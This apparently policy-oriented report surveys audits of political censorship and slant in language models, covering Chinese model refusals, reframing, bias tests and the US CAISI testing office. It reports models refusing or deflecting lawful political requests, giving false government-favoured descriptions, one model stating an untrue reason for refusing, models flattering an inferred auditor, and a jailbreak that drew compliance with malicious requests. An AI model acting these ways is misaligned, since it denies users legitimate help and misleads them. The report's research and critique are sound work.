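Training experiments show how political content can get into a model, but measuring how much of it reaches users requires auditing the finished model. A model can withhold information by refusing to answer, by leaving out what the question asked for, or by giving a false answer, and refusals are the easiest of these to count.

### Refusals in Chinese models

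For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (PNAS Nexus, February 2026), Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the subjects from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. They asked each model the whole set in 100 separate conversations (fewer for Baidu's Ernie Bot), in random order.

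In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five models from outside China, all versions of GPT or Llama 2, refused between 0% and 2.8%.

The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, by about 150 characters on average even after Pan and Xu removed the refusals. This is weaker evidence because most of the gap comes from GPT-4o, which wrote nearly 1,000 characters per answer. Without GPT-4o, the gap is about 30 characters.

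To measure accuracy, Pan and Xu counted answers that missed the key facts entirely. The rates ranged from 8% to 22% for Chinese models and from 6% to 10% for the GPT models. The scoring agreed with human judges 83% of the time, so small differences mean little, but DeepSeek's 22% stands out. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. That error could be plain ignorance. An answer about internet censorship looks more like evasion, because it said that the government manages the internet according to law and left out the Great Firewall.

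A Chinese model might refuse a question because it was trained on censored Chinese text, not because its developer made it refuse. To test this, Pan and Xu repeated the questions in English with every model except Ernie Bot. If Chinese text were the main cause, the Chinese models should have refused far less often in English. They refused somewhat less often, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese models and the rest. The translations weaken this test a little. The Chinese prompt about the 1959–1961 famine uses the official name, roughly "three years of difficulty", while the English prompt asks about the "Great Chinese Famine". The blunter English wording may have caused extra refusals, hiding part of the effect of language.

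Pan and Xu separately examined 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects such as Mao Zedong, China's charity law and George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The gap in refusals was much smaller on these questions. If weaker technology or different customers alone explained the gap, the Chinese models should have done badly here too. Excluding refusals, DeepSeek's answers averaged about 590 characters on these questions, compared with about 400 on the full set, while the average length of GPT-4's answers hardly changed.

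This is good evidence against a general lack of ability, but it doesn't rule out the training data as the cause. Pan and Xu checked that a subject was less sensitive by searching for it on Baidu, a censored search engine, so the less sensitive subjects are also those with plentiful Chinese text. A model trained on that text would know less about the other subjects even if its developer had done nothing to restrict its answers. But ignorance would more naturally produce wrong answers than refusals, and it can't easily explain refusals in English, in which the same events are well documented.

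ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, came out before China's rules on AI services took effect in August 2023. This is consistent with the rules causing refusals, but it is only one model, and its academic origins may also explain why it refused less. Pan and Xu do not claim to have proved that regulation caused the refusals, because they compared existing models that differ in many ways besides the law they fall under. The models they tested date from 2023 and 2025, so the percentages do not show how Chinese chatbots behave now.

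### Changing only the country

A high refusal rate may just mean that a model is cautious. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, accounted for this by changing one feature of a request at a time. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, each in three versions set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place. Only the city names and the word for the government differed between versions. They tested newer models, including the Chinese models Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6 and the American models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

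| Share of requests refused, in English | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

This is close to a reversal test that an outsider can run, since the request stays the same while the government changes. Kimi, for example, offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city but directed the user to official channels when the cities were Chinese.

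Liu and colleagues also varied whether a request supported or opposed the government, and whether it was meant to express an opinion or organise people. The Chinese models refused 54% of requests to organise people in support of the government, compared with 42% of requests that only criticised it. Research on Chinese social media had found that censors had a similar priority, often leaving criticism alone but removing posts that might bring people together. The models are stricter, because they also refuse many requests that only criticise. They don't seem to be confusing criticism with mobilisation, since three of the four models correctly recognised criticism as non-mobilising 95% of the time when asked to classify the requests instead of fulfilling them.

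A direct comparison of Chinese and American models gave a much less stable result. On a separate set of harmful requests, the Chinese models' extra refusals were 18 percentage points more concentrated on political subjects, a difference that could easily be chance. It disappeared when Liu and colleagues left out GPT-4o and Gemini. The place-name experiment is more convincing evidence of what a model reacts to, because each model serves as its own control, but it doesn't show how the model came to react that way.

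When the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap in refusals between China and a foreign democracy shrank from 62 points to about 20. Much of the change came from models deflecting requests instead of refusing them. In Chinese, 23% of the answers to political requests were deflections, such as advice to use official channels, compared with 2% in English. Counting only refusals would therefore make the models seem much more helpful in Chinese than they were.

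### Answers that drop the subject

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) also found few refusals in DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. In early 2025, the researchers asked the model, nearly always in Chinese, to comment on 646 topics taken from articles that Chinese censors had suppressed. Twelve prompts (1.9%) produced an error message or a blank. In another 72 cases (about 11%), the reasoning mentioned the topic but the answer contained none of the prompt's keywords.

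The model could evidently write about these topics, so missing training data can't fully explain the omissions. The 11% figure is rough because counting keywords misclassifies paraphrases as omissions. None of the 20 comparison prompts on subjects unrelated to China produced an omission, but 20 prompts are too few to rule out the same rate, since a set that size would show none about one time in ten even if the true rate were 11%.

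Qiu and colleagues also pasted R1's reasoning into a related model, DeepSeek-V3, and treated the reply as what R1 would have said without suppression. V3's replies often contained words missing from R1's answers, such as "transparency" and "fact". But the missing words also included "review", "suggestion" and "improve", so V3 may have been critiquing the pasted text instead of answering the question. This makes the comparison much weaker evidence than the 72 omissions.

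### From refusal to reframing

A model can also give a long, relevant answer that repeats the government's version of the subject. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, looked for this in nine small open-weight models that can read images, seven of them Chinese. In most of the 21,708 trials, the models described pictures related to sensitive subjects such as protests, dissidents and detention camps. Two language models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, judged separately whether each answer was a refusal and whether it advanced the Chinese government's account. One answer presented a column of tanks near Tiananmen Square as a military parade, and another called a detention facility a vocational training centre.

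Across four successive versions of Alibaba's Qwen, the refusal rate was 9.0%, 5.4%, 2.0% and 4.6%. The share of answers that reframed the subject in the government's favour rose from 4.8% to 7.2%, 21.4% and 33.0%. Yang and colleagues describe this as censorship moving from refusal to reframing.

That description is only partly right. Even if every refusal by the oldest version had turned into a reframed answer, this would account for only 9 points of the 28-point rise in reframing. Newer versions wrote about four times as much, which gives them more room for official phrases. They are probably also better at recognising what a picture shows, and a model can't reframe an event it hasn't recognised. The four versions also differ in size and design, and they are too few to establish a trend statistically. The rise is still large enough to take seriously, whatever caused it.

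Reframing appeared in 16% of answers to Chinese prompts and 6% of answers to English prompts. Every model reframed more often in Chinese, including the two Western ones, which is consistent with what Waight and colleagues found in commercial chatbots. The Chinese models reframed 3.2 times as often as the Western ones when Claude classified the answers, but only 1.6 times as often when GPT-5.5 did. With only two Western models for comparison, the difference between Chinese and Western models was not statistically significant. Reframing appeared in 18% of the Chinese models' answers about sensitive pictures, compared with 4% of their answers about pictures such as the standard portrait of Mao.

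Reframing is harder to detect than refusal because it has no fixed vocabulary. Most refusals contain a phrase such as "I cannot", and a simple search by Yang and colleagues found 73% of refusals but less than 5% of reframed answers. To find the rest, a tester has to know what happened and decide whether the wording favours the government. Three human experts agreed almost perfectly about which answers were refusals, but much less about which were reframed. Both AI judges missed more than half of the answers that most of the experts had identified as reframed, so the true rates of reframing are probably higher than the reported ones.

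Users are less able than testers to recognise a false answer, because someone who has never heard of the detention camps has no reason to doubt a confident description of a training centre. China's limit on needless refusals could therefore leave users worse informed if models give false answers instead of refusing.

### When the answer key is disputed

Auditors need a reference answer to judge a model's answer false, and on some questions the reference answer is political. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) tested 17 models on ten questions about Taiwan, in English and in traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan. GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o Mini passed all ten in both languages, while DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 Max passed none.

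To pass, an answer had to acknowledge the sovereignty and self-government of the Republic of China (Taiwan) and avoid phrases such as "One China principle". Taken literally, this rule fails an answer that accurately describes Beijing's position and attributes it to Beijing. Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, wrote the rules and did most of the scoring. Ko discloses this and has published the test, but the test largely measures agreement with one side in the dispute, and an official in Beijing could produce the opposite ranking by reversing the scoring rules. A fairer test would score factual questions, such as who Taiwan's president is, separately from questions about Taiwan's status.

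Ko also concludes too much from ten questions. Ko reports language bias in 15 of the 17 models, but five of the models had identical results in both languages. Ko also suggests that Chinese developers deliberately tuned their models to spread Beijing's view abroad, because three Chinese models did worse in English. Two of those did worse by only one question, and a fourth Chinese model, MiniMax M2, did slightly better in English. The third, DeepSeek Chat, passed five questions in Chinese and only one in English. Its results differed on four questions, all in the same direction, which would happen by chance one time in eight.

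Ko also offers more ordinary explanations. An international standard for country codes lists Taiwan as a province of China, and airlines, shops and databases everywhere copy it. Taiwan's strict copyright law may also discourage developers from training on Taiwanese text. Nobody has yet measured how much either matters.

### American models and foreign rulers

American models also decline to criticise some authoritarian leaders. The main evidence is the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026). The board is a group of outside experts that reviews Meta's content decisions and is funded by Meta through an independent trust. In March 2026 it tested ten models from six companies, including Meta, on five countries that punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five places that don't (Britain, Chile, Japan, Taiwan and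 the United States). It questioned the models in English from Australia and collected 13,524 answers.

When the board asked for a protest flyer or a satirical limerick, the models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive countries and 14% of those about the permissive ones. These are averages, and the models differed widely. The board's text gives figures for eight of them.

| Share of flyers and limericks refused | Permissive places | Restrictive countries |
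|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 made all five requested flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III, but none against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince or the king of Thailand. When it refused to make one about Turkey's president, it said it couldn't target any political figure "regardless of country", which was untrue. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reports that Meta declined to comment and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond.

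The board lists possible causes without claiming to know which is correct: bias in the training data, side effects of post-training, and company policies adopted under direct or indirect government influence. Board member Suzor adds in *An Export We Don't Want* that inadequate checking by companies could explain many of the effects without deliberate censorship.

Government pressure on the companies is the least likely of these explanations for most of the pattern. Turkey had a court block some of Grok's posts in 2025, but Grok 4 Fast refused none of these requests, and Gemini 3 Pro made every requested flyer against Turkey's president. A company-wide policy of obeying foreign speech laws is also a poor explanation, because Google's two models behaved so differently.

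Caution about users' safety explains more. The models refused flyers more often than limericks, and a flyer could get someone arrested. The board illustrates the harm with protesters in Brisbane who want to criticise China or Saudi Arabia, but its prompt placed the protest in the country concerned and did not say that the user was in Australia. A model that took the prompt literally had some reason for caution. The answers to opinion questions are consistent with this. Models were less likely to say that a government deserved support if it was restrictive. When they advised against protesting in restrictive countries, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive places. These explanations don't read like propaganda, though they are not reliable accounts of why a model answered as it did.

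Caution can't explain everything, since criticising the president of Taiwan is safe and legal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places. Perhaps it had learned to treat anything close to a dispute with China as delicate. (The board's breakdown for Taiwan contradicts its text for several other models, apparently because some rows are in the wrong order, but the figures for this model agree.)

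The board's estimate of the size of the effect is very uncertain because it chose only ten places, which differ in much more than their speech laws. Liu and colleagues' experiment has a stronger design and supports the finding for China. The American models they tested refused 23% of requests set in China and none of the same requests when set in a foreign democracy. Both teams tested models through developer interfaces, and the board switched off optional filters, so an ordinary chatbot may refuse more or less often.

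### Separating law, training data and company choice

Auditors can narrow down the cause of a refusal by testing the same model at different stages. Qwen3 Max's server returned an error when Ko asked whether Taiwan is a country, which suggests a filter outside the model. If a model's weights are open, a tester can check for such a filter by running a downloaded copy. If the copy still refuses, the tester can try the version from before post-training, if the developer has released it. If a model discusses Tiananmen Square after pretraining but refuses after post-training, a lack of knowledge alone doesn't explain the refusal. Comparing Chinese and English prompts is a weaker test because post-training can also work differently in each language.

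To isolate the law's effect, researchers need models from the same company that fall under different rules. China exempts models that a company doesn't offer to the mainland public, so a tester could compare an exempt model with a similar one the company has filed with the regulator. Several such pairs, or several companies' models from before and after a new rule, would be much better evidence than ChatGLM alone. If a company released the same model in both markets to save money, the comparison would show no difference even though the law had shaped both.

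The effect of company choice is easier to see among models released under the same law. The Chinese models from 2023 that Pan and Xu tested had refusal rates from 10% to 60%. BaiChuan and Ernie Bot both came out after the rules took effect, yet their rates differed by 28 percentage points. The law therefore did not set a single refusal rate, and developers' decisions or their data must account for much of the difference. But the law is vague, so developers who seem to be choosing freely may be guessing what the regulator wants.

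## Surveys and bias tests: can political neutrality be measured?

No agreed standard of neutrality exists, so Ko could decide what counted as a neutral answer about Taiwan. The American government has much the same freedom when it requires its suppliers to provide neutral models. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) noted that companies had no clear way to comply, and Andrew Hall of Stanford wrote in *AI's Political Architecture* that the administration had not yet explained how to define or measure ideological bias. The budget office's memo later suggested paired prompts but set no passing score.

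Companies, universities and newspapers have built their own tests of political slant, meaning a lean towards one political side in a model's answers, as judged by a stated method. These tests rank the same models differently, so even without designing a test, the government can influence how a model ranks by choosing which one to use.

### Political questionnaires

The oldest method is to give a model a questionnaire written for people and turn the options it picks into a score. The Political Compass Test does this with 62 statements. Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* describes a version based on opinion surveys. Researchers asked nine models nearly 1,500 Pew Research questions and compared the answers with those of the American public and of 60 groups within it.

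*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) tested six models with the Political Compass, a short Pew questionnaire and 1,540 Pew survey questions. All six leaned left on all three. For each survey question, Törnberg and Schimmel compared the distribution of a model's answers with the distribution among each party's supporters. Suppose 70% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans support a policy, and everyone else opposes it. A model that supports it in 60% of its answers is 10 points from the Democrats and 30 from the Republicans, so it counts as closer to the Democrats on that question. The models were closer to the Democrats on 57% to 63% of the questions. But a model that supported the policy in 51% of its answers would also count as closer to the Democrats, so these percentages don't measure how far left a model leaned.

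Törnberg and Schimmel then repeated the 500 most partisan questions with an opening sentence in which the user claimed to be a conservative Republican. The share of questions on which the models were closer to the Democrats fell from 70–77% to 14–43%. When the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat, the share rose only to 85–93%. They attribute this difference to the models already treating the person setting a multiple-choice survey as someone who wanted left-leaning answers. The models named a researcher, pollster or academic 94% of the time when asked to describe this person. They chose the Democratic answer 75% of the time when asked which answer the person wanted to hear.

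A questionnaire score depends partly on who seems to be asking. The lean may still be real, and Törnberg and Schimmel don't claim otherwise. Some of the imbalance was unavoidable, since a share of 75% can rise by only 25 points but can fall by 75. They also found that the models that started furthest left moved furthest right (a correlation of 0.80), which they take as a sign that models adapt to their audience. With only six models, chance would produce a correlation that strong about one time in eighteen. Models that start further left also have further to move if they all end up in roughly the same place.

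Whoever writes a questionnaire also has to decide where the political centre is. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, published by the conservative Manhattan Institute) argues that political-orientation tests have calibration biases of their own. A test whose centre is too far to the right will make a moderate look left-wing.

### Paired prompts

A tester can avoid having to define the political centre by asking a model to do the same task for both sides. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task. One prompt might ask for a persuasive essay in favour of a Democratic health policy, and the other for one in favour of a Republican policy. A second model then grades whether the two answers are equally detailed, helpful and well supported. Three careful paragraphs for one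 party and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score. The grader separately records refusals and whether each answer acknowledges the opposing view.

Even-handedness scores in November 2025 were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Anthropic regards the first four models as about equal.

Anthropic's test is capture in the strict sense, because the company controlled a measurement on which its own standing depended. Anthropic wrote the questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded every model, including itself. The Claude models also ran with standing instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran with none. Fortune (2025) noted that the results appeared as the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI".

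Anthropic seems to have used its control over the test fairly. Two rivals scored higher than its own models, and it published the questions and grading instructions so that others could repeat the test. When GPT-5 graded a sample, its verdict on even-handedness matched Claude's 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. But models may share a bias, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* adds that the two graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a polite answer that didn't do what the prompt asked. Llama 4's score, the most striking in the test, therefore depends most on which model does the grading.

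The test uses single exchanges, mainly about American politics. *Clash of Languages* (2026) applies the same grading scheme to prompts in different languages and finds that a model's neutrality changes with the language. The test also measures equal treatment rather than accuracy, so a model that wrote equally good essays for and against a false claim would get full marks.

### Graded conversations

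OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that grades single answers instead of pairs. It uses about 500 prompts, five for each of 100 topics. The five range from an angry liberal question to an angry conservative one, with a neutral question in the middle. GPT-5 checks each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. It then scores the answer from 0 (no bias) to 1.

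OpenAI's older models had the worst bias scores, 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, while GPT-5's bias score was about 30% lower than its predecessors'. Angry liberal prompts increased bias more than angry conservative ones. OpenAI tested only its own models, so the results don't show whether other companies' models are more or less biased. The post gives only sample prompts and simplified grading instructions, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

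OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers show signs of bias. The total includes answers about recipes and computer code. If one answer in a hundred were political, 0.01% of all answers would be 1% of the political ones. The evaluation also leaves out web search, where the choice of sources can introduce a slant.

### Ratings by voters

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had voters judge the slant of 24 models from eight companies. They asked the models 30 political questions and showed Americans pairs of answers without naming the models. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 judgements from 10,007 people, or about 18 each. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. They rated Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most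 slanted. Stanford GSB reports that users saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. A short instruction to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, particularly among Republicans.

The strongest part of this evidence is that Democrats agreed, since they had no partisan reason to find a slant in their own favour. But a reader can mistake an unwelcome fact for bias. The researchers limited this problem by asking mostly about trade-offs between values, which facts can't settle. A vote would be a bad way to grade answers to a factual question, such as whether vaccines cause autism.

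The Washington Post later used questions from this research. Schaul (2026) reports in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* that the model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments on nearly every question and only right-leaning arguments on one. Gemini gave arguments from both sides more than 90% of the time. Even Grok drew more on the left's arguments than on the right's overall. The newspaper has a content deal with OpenAI, so it had little reason to make ChatGPT look bad.

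### Different rankings of the same models

Two of these tests covered several of the same models.

| Model | Political Compass (−2 is left, +2 is right) | Even-handedness on Anthropic's test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.42 | 66% |
| GPT-5 | −1.10 to −1.18 | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.10 to −1.18 | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 | −1.23 (Flash version) | 97% (Pro version) |

Llama 4 was nearest the centre on the questionnaire but last for even-handedness. Gemini was furthest from the centre and first for even-handedness, though the two tests used different versions of it, and voters also rated Gemini models the most neutral. These results are compatible because the questionnaire records which answer a model gives when it has to choose one, while paired prompts measure whether it helps both sides equally well. A model can lean towards one side on the first test and still do well on the second.

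Reports on GPT models in 2026 conflict more directly. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a Swedish study in which GPT stood out for neutral, balanced texts. A few months earlier, the Post had found ChatGPT's model almost entirely one-sided. The studies used different questions, tasks and countries, which may explain the difference. But under the American rules each agency judges the evidence for itself, so an official could cite the Post to exclude OpenAI or Chalmers to keep it.

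### Approximations to neutrality

A perfectly neutral model is probably impossible. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero on its own bias test. Anthropic points out that the more aspects a test covers, the fewer models will pass. If a model treated both sides equally on each of ten independent aspects 95% of the time, it would do so on all ten only about 60% of the time.

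Neutrality also requires a midpoint, which depends on whose opinions count. A position halfway between the American parties may be far from the centre in Sweden. Where the evidence favours one party's claim, an answer halfway between the parties is wrong.

Researchers have therefore proposed substitutes. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) proposes judging an answer by whether people on different sides approve of it at similar rates. An answer with 70% approval from both parties would do better than one with 90% from one and 50% from the other. A bland answer that both sides disliked equally would also count as balanced, so testers need to require a minimum level of approval.

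*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) gives the grader a left-wing and a right-wing answer to each question and asks where the model's answer falls between them, from 1 (left) to 5 (right). It scores helpfulness separately, so that a model gains nothing by avoiding a position. Whoever writes the two reference answers can shift the result. Suppose the reference answers are at 20 and 80 on a left-to-right scale of opinion, with a midpoint of 50. Replacing the right-wing answer with a more extreme one at 100 moves the midpoint to 60, so a model's unchanged answer at 50 now appears left of center.

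A tester can also look for models that differ from the rest, without setting a standard for neutrality. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 stood out from mostly Western models on 100 questions about China but not on 100 about American politics. The paper acknowledges that comparing it with Chinese models might have changed the result. The method also can't detect a slant that all the models share, and a neutral model compared with them would stand out.

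*Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (Wachter, Radloff and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical technique from educational testing to try to remove human judgement from the scoring, although people still have to choose the questions.

### Do developers cause the slant?

The case against developers rests mainly on the differences between their models. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) summarizes a TechCrunch report on a study of nearly 500 races in that year's American elections. The researchers told two models to name one candidate to vote for, without hedging. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%. OpenAI objected that the study used a developer interface and doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The instruction also ruled out declining to choose, which is the most neutral response. Even so,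 a cause common to all models can't explain why these two favored opposite parties.

The Swedish study also suggests that a developer's choice may affect a model's political leaning. Its researchers gave six models 77 kinds of writing task on 107 political issues and compared just over 148,000 texts with the parties' positions. Grok differed markedly from the other models on migration, crime and gender. Bastiaan Bruinsma, one of the researchers, noted that Elon Musk has said he wants Grok to be closer to his own outlook.

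The other five models are evidence against the charge. They favoured no Swedish party and usually ended up near the middle, according to Chalmers University of Technology. In the United States, nearly all the models lean the same way, although their makers compete with each other and have different owners and politics. DeepSeek-R1 tied with Gemini as the furthest left on the Political Compass, and a Chinese company has no obvious reason to promote the views of American progressives. Shared training text, or a shared habit of rewarding answers that sound considerate, would explain this better than a decision by each company to help the Democrats.

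The shared lean therefore probably comes mostly from common data and methods, while the differences between models probably come mostly from their developers. This makes the shared lean poor evidence that anyone deliberately built a partisan model. Developers still bear some responsibility if they know about the lean and choose to leave it in place, because a one-line instruction reduced the slant that voters perceived.

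### CAISI's narrative score

The American government has applied its own political test to Chinese models. CAISI reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. The test's original set had 190 open questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

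Each question comes with a list of narratives that the marker checks for in the answer. CAISI defines the score as the average percentage of these narratives that a model aligns with, so an answer that repeats one of four scores 25%. CAISI's announcement says that it built its private benchmarks with academic institutions and other federal agencies. The announcement doesn't say who wrote the narratives, who decided that they were misleading, or whether people or a model marked the answers, and it leaves the method to a longer technical report.

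Ticong (2025) reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that DeepSeek V3.1 scored 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. Ticong describes these figures as shares of responses, but CAISI defines the score differently. On CAISI's definition, 12% could mean that a few answers repeated every talking point or that many answers repeated one. The American models' scores also show that a model can get a few per cent without any Chinese censorship, through ordinary errors by the model or the marker.

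Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, later scored 7% in English and about 26% in Chinese. CAISI had enlarged the set of questions and narratives by then, so these scores don't show that it is twice as compliant as DeepSeek V3.1. For simplicity, suppose each question has one narrative. A model that repeats the narrative in 5 answers out of 100 scores 5%. If the tester adds 20 harder questions and the same model repeats the narrative in 10 of them, its score rises to 15 out of 120, or 12.5%.

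CAISI handled this change properly. It warned readers not to compare the two sets of scores, and it ran older models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1-0528, on the enlarged set. Kimi's score in Chinese can therefore be compared with R1-0528's, and the two were close.

There is a serious reason for such a test. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026) argues that cheap, freely downloadable Chinese models carry the party's ideology into software around the world without further action from Beijing. Evidence from outside the American government also supports CAISI's general finding. CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes three European assessments that found Chinese content controls in models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. The assessments were done by Estonia's foreign intelligence service, a non-profit group and researchers with Swedish government funding. Estonia and Sweden have their own security interests,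 but the university studies of refusals reached similar results.

The score does poorly on the reversal test because it has no American counterpart. The commerce secretary, whose department published the DeepSeek results, used them to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". In a matching test, CAISI would ask every model about misleading claims by the American government, and outsiders would choose the claims. CAISI could run both tests without weakening its findings about China. Its more recent reports on two other Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, give no narrative score, so readers cannot track the score over time.

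### Making a bias test hard to capture

Testers have fewer ways to skew results if they commit to their methods in advance. CAISI did this with its benchmarks for evaluating DeepSeek V4 Pro, so it couldn't drop those on which the Chinese model did well. A deadline can similarly limit officials' discretion over publication. Remler wants the Commerce Department to publish its assessments within 72 hours of a Chinese model's release. That would make it harder for officials to delay an awkward result, but would also leave them little time to check it.

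A tester who writes every question can easily concentrate on subjects that embarrass one party. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* avoids this by basing its questions on established opinion surveys and real Reddit posts, with only light editing. Pairing the prompts helps with grading, because anyone can swap the two sides and check whether the grader's verdict changes.

Raters from both parties are the part of a bias test that an official would find hardest to control, provided that the tester publishes each party's ratings separately. The official would have to sway people who disagree with each other. But recruiting thousands of raters for every new version of a model is slow and expensive. Automated graders from several companies are a reasonable substitute if the tester regularly checks them against a sample of human judgements.

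Publishing a bias test can make it easier for vendors to train models to pass it. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) used the categories in Anthropic's published test to create 3,240 new pairs of prompts, then trained a small Llama model on answers to them to make it more even-handed. That goal is legitimate, but a vendor could use the same method to make a model balanced on the tested topics and leave it slanted on the rest. Keeping the current questions secret would make this harder. So would requiring results from at least two different methods, named before vendors bid, because a model trained to do well on paired prompts could still look slanted to voters.

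## Case report: the United States government's AI testing office

CAISI was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it and shifted its focus towards national security and competition with China. Its duties now include testing American and foreign models, but it has a stake in how the American models score because it also promotes American AI. According to NIST, its duties include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and helping to secure American dominance of international standards.

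On 30 September 2025, Lutnick announced CAISI's first big report on Chinese models with the words "American AI dominates". CAISI had compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks and found some very large differences. Under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. But "dominates" was an exaggeration for other results. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, GPT-5 scored 89.8% and DeepSeek V3.1 scored 89.0%, according to figures CAISI published that December. Nothing suggests that Lutnick's boast affected the scores.

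### Two directors and a deleted page

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, which the government had declared a supply chain risk the month before. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that people attributed the removal partly to the administration's dislike of the company. A reasonable objection to Burns was that he would have been testing his former employer's models during its dispute with the government. But his career history was public when officials chose him, and he had little time in four days to produce test results that anyone could dislike.

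Chris Fall, who had earlier run the Energy Department's science office, took over. At about the same time, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage CAISI: Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The invitation became public only in October, when The Information reported it. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarises that report.

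On 5 May CAISI announced its testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It said in the announcement that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The page was gone by the following Monday, and the link later led to CAISI's general website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The Commerce Department gave no reason. Two people familiar with CAISI told Transformer that its testing continued as before, so the deletion seems to have removed a public record of the agreements without affecting the agreements themselves.

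### The order to stop publishing

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the order invites developers to give the government certain new models up to 30 days before giving them to other partners. The order tells the treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to create a classified process for measuring how well models can attack computer systems. The three agencies also decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered", and the NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers.

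A week later the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. CAISI was to continue testing and share its findings inside the government. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's article. Asked about the pause, a White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied it, saying that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

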